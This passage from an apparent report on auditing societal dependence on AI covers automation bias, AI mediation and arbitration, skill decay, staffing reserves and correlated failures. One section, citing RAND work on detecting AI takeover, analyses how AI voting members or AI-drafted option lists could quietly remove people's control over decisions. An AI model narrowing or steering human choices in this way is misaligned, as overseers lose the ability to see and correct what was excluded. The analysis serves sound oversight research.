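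The course clearly didn't make these physicians immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. A general course on AI is also a poor test of the reply. Direct training in checking would mean having caseworkers review hundreds of drafts and telling them each time what they had missed.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models produced the ratings, so the physicians had more help with checking, but the result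 isn't evidence that they got better at checking recommendations on their own. The light might also stay green if all the models made the same mistake.

Both sides of this argument also tend to overlook people who know the right answer and abandon it. The physicians in the dermatology experiment did this 17 times. More practice at dermatology wouldn't obviously have helped, because their first answers were correct. They needed a reason to trust their own judgement, or a better way to tell whether a citation proves anything. A missed planted error doesn't by itself distinguish this failure from ignorance, so auditors need to record people's first judgements too. If most of the caseworkers who sign a planted error had the right answer beforehand, the agency should examine its quotas and approval screen before it pays for practice.

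The agency could test the argument on its own staff by randomly dividing its 400 caseworkers into three groups. Each week, caseworkers in the first group would each decide one claim by hand, those in the second would spend the same time checking drafts with planted errors and getting immediate feedback, and those in the third would work as usual. After six months, all three groups would review drafts containing kinds of error that nobody had seen in training. About 170 planted errors per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45% to 60%, though the test would need somewhat more if caseworkers differ widely. If the second group did as well as the first, the agency could keep competent reviewers without having them decide claims by hand, but it would still need other people who could decide claims in an outage.

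## Auditing deliberation and dispute resolution

An auditor can plant errors among benefit decisions because somebody knows which decisions are right. A quarrel between neighbours about noise, or a town's decision about what to build on an empty site, may have no right answer to check against. Much of the value lies in the process, which requires people to listen, give reasons and find terms that the losing side can accept. If an AI proposed the same terms that two neighbours would have reached with a human mediator, an auditor who counted only settlements would find no loss, even though the neighbours might be no better at talking to each other in their next dispute.

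Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept a decision as fair when they didn't get their way. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested with 181 online workers whether this depends on more than the result. Participants voted on workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then saw decisions that went against what they had said they wanted. Some participants, chosen at random, could first explore a display of other people's views, with recordings of those people describing the experiences behind them. Those who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate. This was a mild test, since nobody's wages were at stake. It also doesn't show that people need a human listener, because an AI had conducted the interviews for the display.

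Some people only want an answer. Two building firms disputing an invoice, for example, may care mainly about speed, cost and an award they can enforce. The auditor should therefore ask the people who use a function what they need from it before deciding what would count as a loss.

### Where people already use AI

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of dispute resolution, opened an AI arbitrator to customers in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the steps. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties comment on the summary. A human arbitrator reviews both and confirms a structure for the legal analysis. The AI then writes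 the analysis and a proposed award, which the human revises if necessary and issues. The AAA says that it trained the system on more than 1,500 past awards, and that the system cut costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25% in early tests.

Hardly anyone can have come to depend on the AI arbitrator yet. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. That month the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of the outcome based on its own documents. A firm may settle quietly after a prediction that it will probably lose, so an auditor who counted only awards would miss some of the AI's influence.

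Consumer disputes are far more numerous. eBay's software has reportedly handled about 60 million a year, most of them without a human mediator. Much of this kind of software follows fixed rules, such as refunding a buyer if the seller can't show that the parcel arrived. It predates language models and might keep working without them.

Judges may generally use AI for help but not to decide cases. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) notes that the Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, and that in April 2025 a working group at France's highest civil court called human control indispensable. In October 2025, two US federal judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern and a law clerk had used ChatGPT and Perplexity while preparing orders that contained errors. Such cases come to light because of the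 errors, so they are a poor guide to how often court staff use AI.

Governments also use AI to summarise what the public tells them. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). National consultations can be much larger. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a US air-quality rule that changed one number, took three years and attracted 700,000 comments. At two minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 13 years. Many comments are copies of a form letter, which reduces the reading, but officials without AI would probably still have to read a sample.

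### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the best-known experiment in AI mediation in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by which time the language model they used was already old. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

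Groups of about five British adults considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and one model turned these opinions into many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and the system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which ones to show. The members then ranked the chosen statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised statements. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

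To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators could earn a generous bonus for writing the statements their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs with brief training, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals.

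In the main experiments, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 100 for unanimity. It didn't change in another experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions. Mediation therefore seems to have increased agreement, but perhaps the mediator didn't have to be an AI. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The machine also didn't underweight minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. An online assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, gave similar results.

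These experiments measured what people thought of the statements and the issues, but not whether people became better or worse at finding common ground without the machine. An auditor could test this by asking each group to settle one more question face to face, then comparing the results with those of groups that had used a human mediator.

Later work has mostly tried to include more people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that 1,000 residents could form 100 online tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check their own table's statement, which is easier than verifying a single statement that an AI has drawn from 1,000 opinions. The proposal needs a test of what happens to minorities scattered across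 the tables. If one person at every table holds the same view, 100 people hold it, yet it could disappear in the first round because each of them is outnumbered nine to one.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take so much time. This would save people effort but give them no practice at deliberating.

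According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and his co-authors partly anticipated this objection in 2024, writing that a group statement can record a settled disagreement. But the machine selects statements for predicted approval, and people may approve of a vague one because it commits them to nothing.

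AI can also help people deliberate without doing it for them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which a model suggested different wording to people arguing about politics. Mutual understanding improved, and the participants' views on policy didn't shift. *Agora* (2026) uses AI characters to teach people how to find consensus.

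### Counting who can decide

An AI can also join the group that decides. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure how this affects the people in the group using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree, and it is minimal if it would lose that power if any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

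Suppose five people on a housing panel decide cases by majority. Any three can settle a case, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions, all human. The city then replaces two of the people with AIs that vote.

| Members of the coalition | Number of coalitions | Human places in them |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 1 | 3 |
| Two humans and one AI | 6 | 12 |
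| One human and two AIs | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

People still hold three of the five seats, but they can settle a case without an AI vote only if all three agree. Only one of the ten possible three-member coalitions is all human, and the average number of humans in a coalition has fallen from 3 to 1.8.

The average treats all ten coalitions as equally likely. If both AIs run on the same model, they may nearly always vote together, and the six coalitions that contain only one of them would rarely form. The other four average 1.5 humans. One person who agreed with the AIs could then usually outvote the other two people.

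Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose agency, and the housing panel has combined two of them: human disenfranchisement, in which people leave the deciding group, and AI enfranchisement, in which AIs join it. An auditor needs more than one measure to detect both. If two people left the original panel and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three could decide a case. Every minimal coalition would still be all human but would have two members instead of three. If all five stayed and two AIs joined, a majority would need four votes out of seven. The minimal coalitions would be larger, but only 5 of the 35 would be all human.

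In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A jury that must be unanimous also fits this description, because only all the jurors together can reach a verdict. A single decisive coalition therefore doesn't by itself show that people have lost control, and the auditor has to look at who is in it.

### When the AI drafts the options

The remaining route is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes the options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

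Suppose a five-member council has an empty site that could become a library, a clinic or a playground. Two members prefer the library, then the clinic, then the playground. Two prefer the clinic, then the playground, then the library. The fifth prefers the playground, then the library, then the clinic. An AI reads the public's responses and drafts a paper with two of these options, and the council votes between them.

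| Options in the AI's paper | Result |
|---|---|
| Library and clinic | Library wins 3–2 |
| Clinic and playground | Clinic wins 4–1 |
| Playground and library | Playground wins 3–2 |

Any of the three can win, depending on which one the AI leaves out. In every case, all five voters are human and all ten minimal coalitions contain only humans, so the coalition count would be the same as for a council that had never used AI.

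This example needs preferences that go round in a circle, which may be uncommon. But an AI can change the result even when preferences aren't circular. If all five members would have liked a covered market best and the paper doesn't mention it, they will choose something they like less. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a summary of 4,000 responses that includes only the most frequent suggestions will leave out an unusual idea that might have pleased everyone.

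To look for agenda control, the auditor can ask experienced officials to draw up their own options from the original responses, without seeing the AI's list. The council then ranks the two lists combined. If the top-ranked option is often one that only the officials found, the AI has been narrowing the council's choices. Officials overlook things too, so the auditor should also record how often the winner appears only on the AI's list. She could instead count how often council members add an option to the AI's paper and whether an added option ever wins, which takes less work but is less informative.

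Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. In a withdrawal test, the council would run a whole consultation without AI, from writing the question to explaining the result.

### Five questions for the audit

An auditor can put the same five questions to a court, an arbitration service or a citizens' assembly:

1. Who frames the question and draws up the options?
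2. Who writes the reasons?
3. Can participants restate the opposing case without AI?
4. Do people use the human appeal, and does it change results?
5. Do new mediators and judges still get simple cases to learn on?

A Quebec case shows how hard it can be to establish who wrote the reasons for a decision. An arbitrator dismissed a medical clinic's claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a health authority because it was too late. On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled his award after finding that every legal authority it cited was fictitious. The arbitrator told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. The court concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision. Even if his account is accurate, the clinic suffered harm, because a losing party can't properly challenge a decision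 if the published reasons aren't the ones that led to it.

The fictitious citations revealed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance without such obvious mistakes. As at the claims agency, an auditor can have arbitrators record a first judgement before they open the AI's draft. She can also interview them soon after an award and ask why they rejected the losing side's best argument. An arbitrator who did the reasoning should be able to answer without consulting the award.

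To test whether participants understand each other, the auditor asks them after the discussion to write, without AI, the strongest version of the opposing case. People who hold the opposing view then judge whether each version is fair, without knowing who wrote it. Many people can't state the opposing case well even after an hour of arguing face to face, so the auditor needs to compare participants who had an AI mediator with others who had a human one. If opponents accept 60% of the versions after human mediation, she would need about 170 people with each kind of mediator to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% after AI mediation. She would need somewhat more if members of the same discussion group tend to do equally well.

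An agency can have an appeals process that corrects few of its mistakes. Suppose caseworkers at the invented claims agency sign 220 wrong decisions a week, and half of these leave a claimant with too little money. A hundred claimants appeal each week, and the panel rightly changes 20 decisions. One appeal in five succeeds, but the panel has corrected only 20 of the 110 mistakes that harmed claimants, or 18%. The auditor should also give a second panel the full files for a sample of these appeals, in case the usual panel relies on the AI's evidence summary. If the second panel changes many more decisions, the ordinary appeal isn't an independent check on the AI.

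AI may take over simple cases first. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers its AI arbitrator a possible fit for straightforward contract disputes but "not suitable" for those with live witnesses or complicated facts. This limit protects the parties, but it also means that the AI would take the cases beginners can safely learn on and leave people with the difficult ones. If ten new mediators share 300 simple disputes a year, each gets 30, but that falls to 6 if an AI takes 80% of the disputes. The auditor should count only the cases that each newcomer handles from the first meeting to the written result, not those in which they just reviewed an AI draft.

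Citizens may need practice as well. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide and says they can strengthen people's capacities as citizens. DemocracyNext promotes such assemblies, so an auditor should test the claim. She could give the opposing-case test to people before and after an assembly, and to similar applicants who weren't selected in the lottery for places.

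### Cost, speed and access

The most persuasive argument for these tools is that many people now get no hearing. Arbitrating or suing over a small sum can cost more than the sum. Citizens' assemblies give people a thorough hearing, but Fulay and colleagues note that they often seat only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Caputo argues that AI could also help the public, courts and legislators question government decisions whose records are too long and technical for them to examine today. A person who gets an AI summary of a 200-page document may be better able to object than one who gets only the document.

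The savings claimed so far would not help everyone. If arbitrating a dispute costs $12,000, it isn't worth doing to recover $10,000. A 40% saving lowers the cost to $7,200, which makes the $10,000 claim worth pursuing if the claimant is likely to win. But a customer who is owed $2,000 would still spend more than they could recover. They would need a much cheaper process, probably with much less human review.

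Quinn Emanuel reports that many people in the field doubt whether software can judge a witness's credibility or reach a just result rather than a merely predictable one. These doubts apply less to a contract dispute that both sides want settled on documents. A system trained on past awards may also repeat the habits of past arbitrators, and if people write fewer awards, later systems will have less new human reasoning to train on. The AAA answers most objections by saying that a human arbitrator reviews every award, but the evidence on automation bias is a good reason to test how careful those reviews are.

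Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI say they trust it significantly more than those who don't, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). They may have learned from experience that it works well, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it. The survey can't show whether AI's decisions are fair.

The balance depends heavily on whether a tool adds hearings or replaces them. An AI-drafted decision on a tenant's deposit displaces a judge and takes a case away from a trainee only if the tenant would otherwise have gone before a judge rather than given up her claim. The auditor can compare case numbers from before and after the tool was introduced. If people still hear as many cases as before and the AI handles additional ones, the tool has probably widened access. If human hearings fall by as many cases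 as the AI takes on, it has mostly saved money.

A tool that widens access will also create dependence. Suppose it settles 5,000 small disputes a year that the local court never had the staff to hear. If the tool were withdrawn after one year, those people would be back where they started, but after ten years they might be worse off than before it arrived, because the city might have closed the small-claims court by then.

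## Calculating and maintaining a reserve of competent people

An auditor who knows how well people work unaided still has to find out whether there are enough of them. She can express retained competence as a quantity by multiplying three numbers:

Unaided output = people available × share who pass an unaided test × output of each

Suppose 60% of the 400 caseworkers at the invented claims agency pass. The other 160 might decide some claims correctly, but the auditor counts their output as zero because a competent person would have to check all of it. The 240 who pass each decide 10 claims a week, or 2,400 in total. The backlog grows by 7,600 claims a week and reaches the limit of 20,000 in about 2.6 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks if everyone were competent.

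### How many people the agency needs

The auditor can also start from the length of outage that the agency wants to survive. If A claims arrive each week, the backlog limit is L, the outage lasts T weeks and each person decides u claims a week, then

People needed = (A − L ÷ T) ÷ u

| Length of outage | Claims the agency must decide each week | Competent people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0 |
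| 3 weeks | 3,333 | 334 |
| 4 weeks | 5,000 | 500 |
| 8 weeks | 7,500 | 750 |
| Indefinite | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Even if all 400 caseworkers were competent, the agency couldn't last four weeks without AI. Training the 160 who failed would add less than a week. Simpler tools might help more. If an ordinary benefits calculator raised each caseworker's output from 10 claims a week to 15, a fully competent staff would last five weeks. To last eight weeks at 10 claims each, the agency would need 350 competent people from outside, such as former caseworkers, even if all its own staff passed.

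Managers might decide to prioritise the most urgent claims. If 2,000 of each week's claims come from people who have no food or are about to lose their homes, the agency needs 200 competent caseworkers to keep up with them, and it has 240. But the other claims still pile up, so the agency exceeds its limit just as soon. Staff would also have to identify the urgent claims, which the AI does at present.

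The margin of 40 people is thin, because the agency would fall behind on urgent claims if more than one in six of the 240 were ill or on leave. The 60% may also be an estimate. If the auditor tested 100 caseworkers chosen at random and 60 passed, the 95% confidence interval for the whole agency would be about 207 to 273 competent people.

### How fast skills fade

The reserve also shrinks if nobody practises. If one in five of the 240 people fell below the pass mark over six months, 192 would remain, too few to handle the urgent claims.

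How much skill people lose without practice depends heavily on the kind of skill. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of freshly trained people. People lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that tested accuracy than speed. Deciding claims is cognitive work that has to be accurate, so the agency's staff would probably be prone to these larger losses.

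*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger review of 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months without practice when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. For example, someone whose accuracy rose from 60% to 90% in training would be back at 75% after about 6.5 months. The review covers skills with a physical component, so these figures are only a rough guide to office work.

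Medical studies show that skills fade at different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill at managing emergency airways declines four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, another review, gives 11 weeks as its shortest time to decline, for medical students doing difficult keyhole-surgery tasks. After a year, the beginners in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the confidence interval for errors ran from 25% to 92%.

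Most of this research followed beginners. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few studies designed mainly to measure decay and very little about senior doctors. An auditor therefore can't look up how long a caseworker with twenty years' experience will stay competent. She has to retest some of the people who passed, perhaps after three, six and twelve months.

Research on pilots does cover experienced people. In a simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots had kept their manual control better than their navigation. They describe a 1971 experiment with a similar result, in which pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. However, *Flying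 the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and concluded that automation erodes the fine-motor skills they use for manual control.

### Pilots and reactor operators

Some professions require people to practise. eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a US regulation, requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The supervisor can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is fit to fly.

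This rule keeps pilots in practice at takeoffs and landings, but not necessarily at the skills that fade fastest. The 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so they had presumably met the requirement, but only one completed the navigation test without a significant error.

Practising the right skill may not be enough either. When instruments failed in a simulator, all 16 pilots remarked on a faulty altimeter, but five didn't check it against the working ones, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that their training may have covered only a few familiar failures. An agency that always practised with the same kind of claim might have the same problem.

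Regulators also want pilots to fly by hand during ordinary flights. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*, a regional safety advisory, cites data from three large airlines showing that pilots do this for an average of less than five minutes per flight. The US regulator's guidance, FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), tells airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European guidance, also encourages the practice but is more cautious, asking airlines to consider traffic, weather, workload and the crew's experience first.

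Both documents are advisory, and European airlines' policies vary widely. Some require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude. Researchers could compare the two policies by testing pilots from both kinds of airline in the same simulator. The guidance is weak evidence that a few minutes of manual flying keep a pilot competent.

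Reactor operators have to do more. To keep a US licence active, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, according to the eCFR. They must also complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, pass a written exam and take an operating test every year, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. Operators can use simulated control rooms to practise for accidents they may never see at work.

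This combination would suit the claims agency well, because regular shifts keep people familiar with ordinary work and simulations prepare them for rare events. But the rules reflect what regulators consider sufficient, which may be too little or more than necessary. Testing this properly would require some operators to practise less, and few regulators would allow that in a working reactor.

### The Navy's return to the stars

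According to GPS World's *Naval Academy brings back celestial navigation courses*, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the sun and stars in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended this training in the fleet in 2006. The academy later resumed teaching it as a fallback in case jamming or hacking made GPS unavailable. KPBS (2016) reported that the Navy also wanted to return to the basics of naval training.

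The Navy could restart the lessons because some people still knew the subject, but restoring the skill takes much longer. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that the course had only three hours of lectures and classroom exercises. One person it interviewed thought students could spend a year learning to use a sextant, which measures a star's height above the horizon.

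The U.S. Navy said that nearly 600 midshipmen would finish their summer cruises with a practical understanding of celestial navigation's benefits. Understanding the benefits requires much less skill than finding a ship's position, so an auditor would ask how many officers can find one unaided, and how accurately. Even a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles off, while GPS is accurate to within yards. In mid-ocean, several miles may be good enough, so a fallback can be useful even if it is much worse than what it replaces.

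### Keeping caseworkers in practice

When 20 of the claims agency's caseworkers work without AI, each decides 10 claims a week instead of 25, so the agency decides 300 fewer claims a week. Twelve extra caseworkers using the AI could make up the difference. The loss is the same whichever 20 people do the unaided work, so the agency can choose between ways of maintaining its reserve according to the skills it wants to preserve.

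| Option | Decisions lost each week | Practice per person | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free days, with a different 20 people each day | 300 | One day every four weeks, or about 2 claims | Some skill across all 400 staff, including newcomers |
| Rotating specialists, with a different 20 of the 240 each week | 300 | One week in twelve, or about 10 claims | Speed and routine among people who are already competent |
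| A standing unit of the same 20 people | 300 | All year | Complete skills and working procedures, but in only 20 people |
| A simulator, where a different 20 people each day decide old claims | 500 | One day every four weeks, with immediate feedback | Skill at rare and difficult claims |

The simulator costs more because the time staff spend deciding old claims doesn't help anyone who is waiting. But they find out immediately whether they were right, and their mistakes can't hurt anybody. The agency can also choose rare kinds of claims for them to practice on.

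In an outage, the standing unit could decide only 200 claims a week, a tenth of the urgent ones. It would be most useful for keeping the manual procedures working and teaching other people. The agency would probably do best to keep a small unit for these purposes and give everyone else regular AI-free days.

It isn't clear how often people need to practise. The pilots in the 1971 experiment had lost cognitive skills after a four-month gap, and both the monthly days and the twelve-week rotation leave shorter gaps than that. But two claims a month may be too few. The agency could randomly assign caseworkers to the two schedules and retest them after a year.

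An AI-free day is useful only if people do the whole job. Most airline pilots sometimes turn off the autopilot but leave the flight director on, which calculates how they should move the controls. Casner and colleagues doubt that following its instructions is enough to maintain pilots' instrument-reading skills. Similarly, a caseworker who decides a claim by hand from an AI's summary of the evidence gets no practice at finding the evidence.

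A cheaper option is to leave the AI on and have people follow its work closely enough to keep their skills. The simulator study linked mind-wandering to navigation errors, which is consistent with this idea, but Casner and colleagues question whether people can learn to keep concentrating on a system that rarely fails.

### Records and older software

Skilled people also need tools, information and authority. A navigator who can use a sextant still needs an accurate clock and a current almanac. A caseworker needs the claimant's file, the current rules, a way to calculate the payment and authority to issue it. If the files are in the AI vendor's system and the agency can retrieve only 1,500 a week without it, 240 competent caseworkers can decide only 1,500 claims a week. The backlog then reaches its limit in about 2.4 weeks, and some urgent claims go unanswered.

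The agency should keep a copy of its files that staff can open and search without the AI, either on paper or on a separate computer system. Paper keeps working when the network fails, but it is slow to search and soon goes out of date. Older software is faster and may still calculate payments correctly if somebody updates it whenever the rules change, but it also needs security updates and at least one person who knows how to run it.

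Past decisions are also worth keeping. When the Finnish accountants lost their software, they relearned the work partly by checking their results against the software's old calculations. The agency can test its records by using them on AI-free days, so that a caseworker who can't find the current rent limits can report the problem before an outage.

### Where the next caseworkers come from

Practice keeps today's staff competent, but eventually they leave. Suppose 10% of the agency's caseworkers leave each year, including 10% of the competent ones, and the agency replaces all 40. If 24 of the newcomers learn to decide claims unaided, they replace the 24 competent people who left, and the reserve stays at 240. If only 12 learn, the reserve falls below 200 in the fourth year. If none learn, it falls to 216 after one year and 194 after two, even if nobody who stays forgets how to decide claims.

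The supply of competent newcomers can shrink because employers hire fewer beginners, or because beginners no longer get the practice tasks. An employer may not notice for years, since its experienced staff can still do the work. Training is also a risk for the employer, because a newcomer may learn the job and then leave for a competitor. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research showing that, for this reason, employers hire fewer inexperienced people than would be best for society. If AI makes beginners less useful while they are learning, employers have even less reason to train them.

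### The fall in entry-level employment

Economists disagree about whether this is already happening. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

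Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Both findings are consistent with AI replacing beginners' work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the declines.

Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, and beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. When Lambert and Schindler analysed each factor separately, a large increase in exposure to it (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five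 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

According to Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*, Lambert and Schindler found that entry-level hiring began to fall in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. This timing gives some support to remote work as an explanation for the decline. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

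When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat Lambert and Schindler's analysis with their own payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. They also found slower growth in young people's employment in exposed occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the position.

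Iscenko and Millet (2026) also dispute that an earlier version of the Stanford results showed an effect of AI. Higher interest rates are one possible alternative explanation, since they began rising months before ChatGPT's release. But accounting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the Stanford estimate.

Education is a more serious problem for the Stanford study. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it. In one analysis that adjusted for interest rates, education and remote work together, the gap was about 5 points and not statistically significant. AI could still be a cause, because it may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment would remove part of its effect. Between 2022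 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey (about 2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero) than in the payroll data (13 points).

The payroll records are good evidence that the firms in the sample have hired fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI, but the cause and the national scale remain uncertain. The remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is mainly responsible, bringing trainees into the office with experienced colleagues might solve much of the problem. But if AI is doing the tasks they used to learn on, trainees in the office could still get no practice at work such as weighing a medical report.

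Neither study tested what beginners can do. The claims agency can find out by recording how many claims each newcomer decides without AI in the first two years, then testing whether they can also do so without a colleague's help. If the agency relied on hiring figures alone, it would count a trainee who has only signed AI drafts as a future member of the reserve.

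## Estimating dependence across a whole society

A minister who receives audits of many functions will probably want a single figure for how far the country depends on AI. Averaging the results, the obvious method, would give a misleading figure even if every audit were accurate.

Suppose auditors find that, without AI, nine functions in one country would each lose 5% of their output and ambulance dispatch would lose 90%. The average loss is 13.5%. A second country where all ten functions lost 13.5% would have the same average, but its people would be in much less danger. Weighting the functions by their budgets could even make the first country appear less dependent than the second, because dispatching ambulances costs far less than paying pensions.

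An average also doesn't show whether functions would fail together. Suppose each of the ten functions has a one-in-twenty chance of losing its AI in any given month. If their suppliers have nothing in common, the chance that all ten lose it in the same month is about one in ten trillion. If they all use one model, the chance is one in twenty. The expected number of failures is the same in both countries, but only the country that relies on one model needs a plan for all ten losing AI at once.

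### Fallbacks that count on the same people

Backup plans that would each work alone can fail together if they rely on the same people. To last eight weeks without AI, the invented claims agency needs 350 competent people from outside, even if all 400 of its own caseworkers are competent. Suppose it and two other agencies each plan to call back 350 of the country's 500 former caseworkers. An auditor who examined any one agency would find enough people, but the three agencies together need 1,050. If they split the 500 equally in a national outage, each would get about 167, and the claims agency would reach its backlog limit in 4.6 weeks instead of eight.

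A second AI supplier can be overbooked too. The agency's contract is supposed to raise output from 4,000 to 7,000 claims a week after two weeks, which would let the agency last 4.7 weeks. If other customers switch at the same time and the supplier can provide only half the promised increase, output rises to 5,500 and the agency lasts 3.8 weeks.

To find these conflicts, a national auditor needs every fallback plan to list the people and suppliers it relies on. She can then add up the demands on each and compare the total with what they can provide. The arithmetic is simple, but no single agency has the information to do it.

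### The inoperability model

Functions also need each other's output. If benefit payments stop, some claimants will fall ill, and if hospitals stop, some of the staff who make the payments will be too ill to work. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (Haimes and Jiang, 2001) provides a way to calculate these knock-on losses. It adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how a change in one industry affects the others that buy from it or sell to it.

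Their inoperability input-output model measures each function's loss as a share of its normal output. In its simplest form,

q = Aq + c

Here c lists the direct losses, q lists the total losses, and A is a table of how much of each function's loss passes to each of the others. A function's total loss is its direct loss plus what it loses because other functions have failed.

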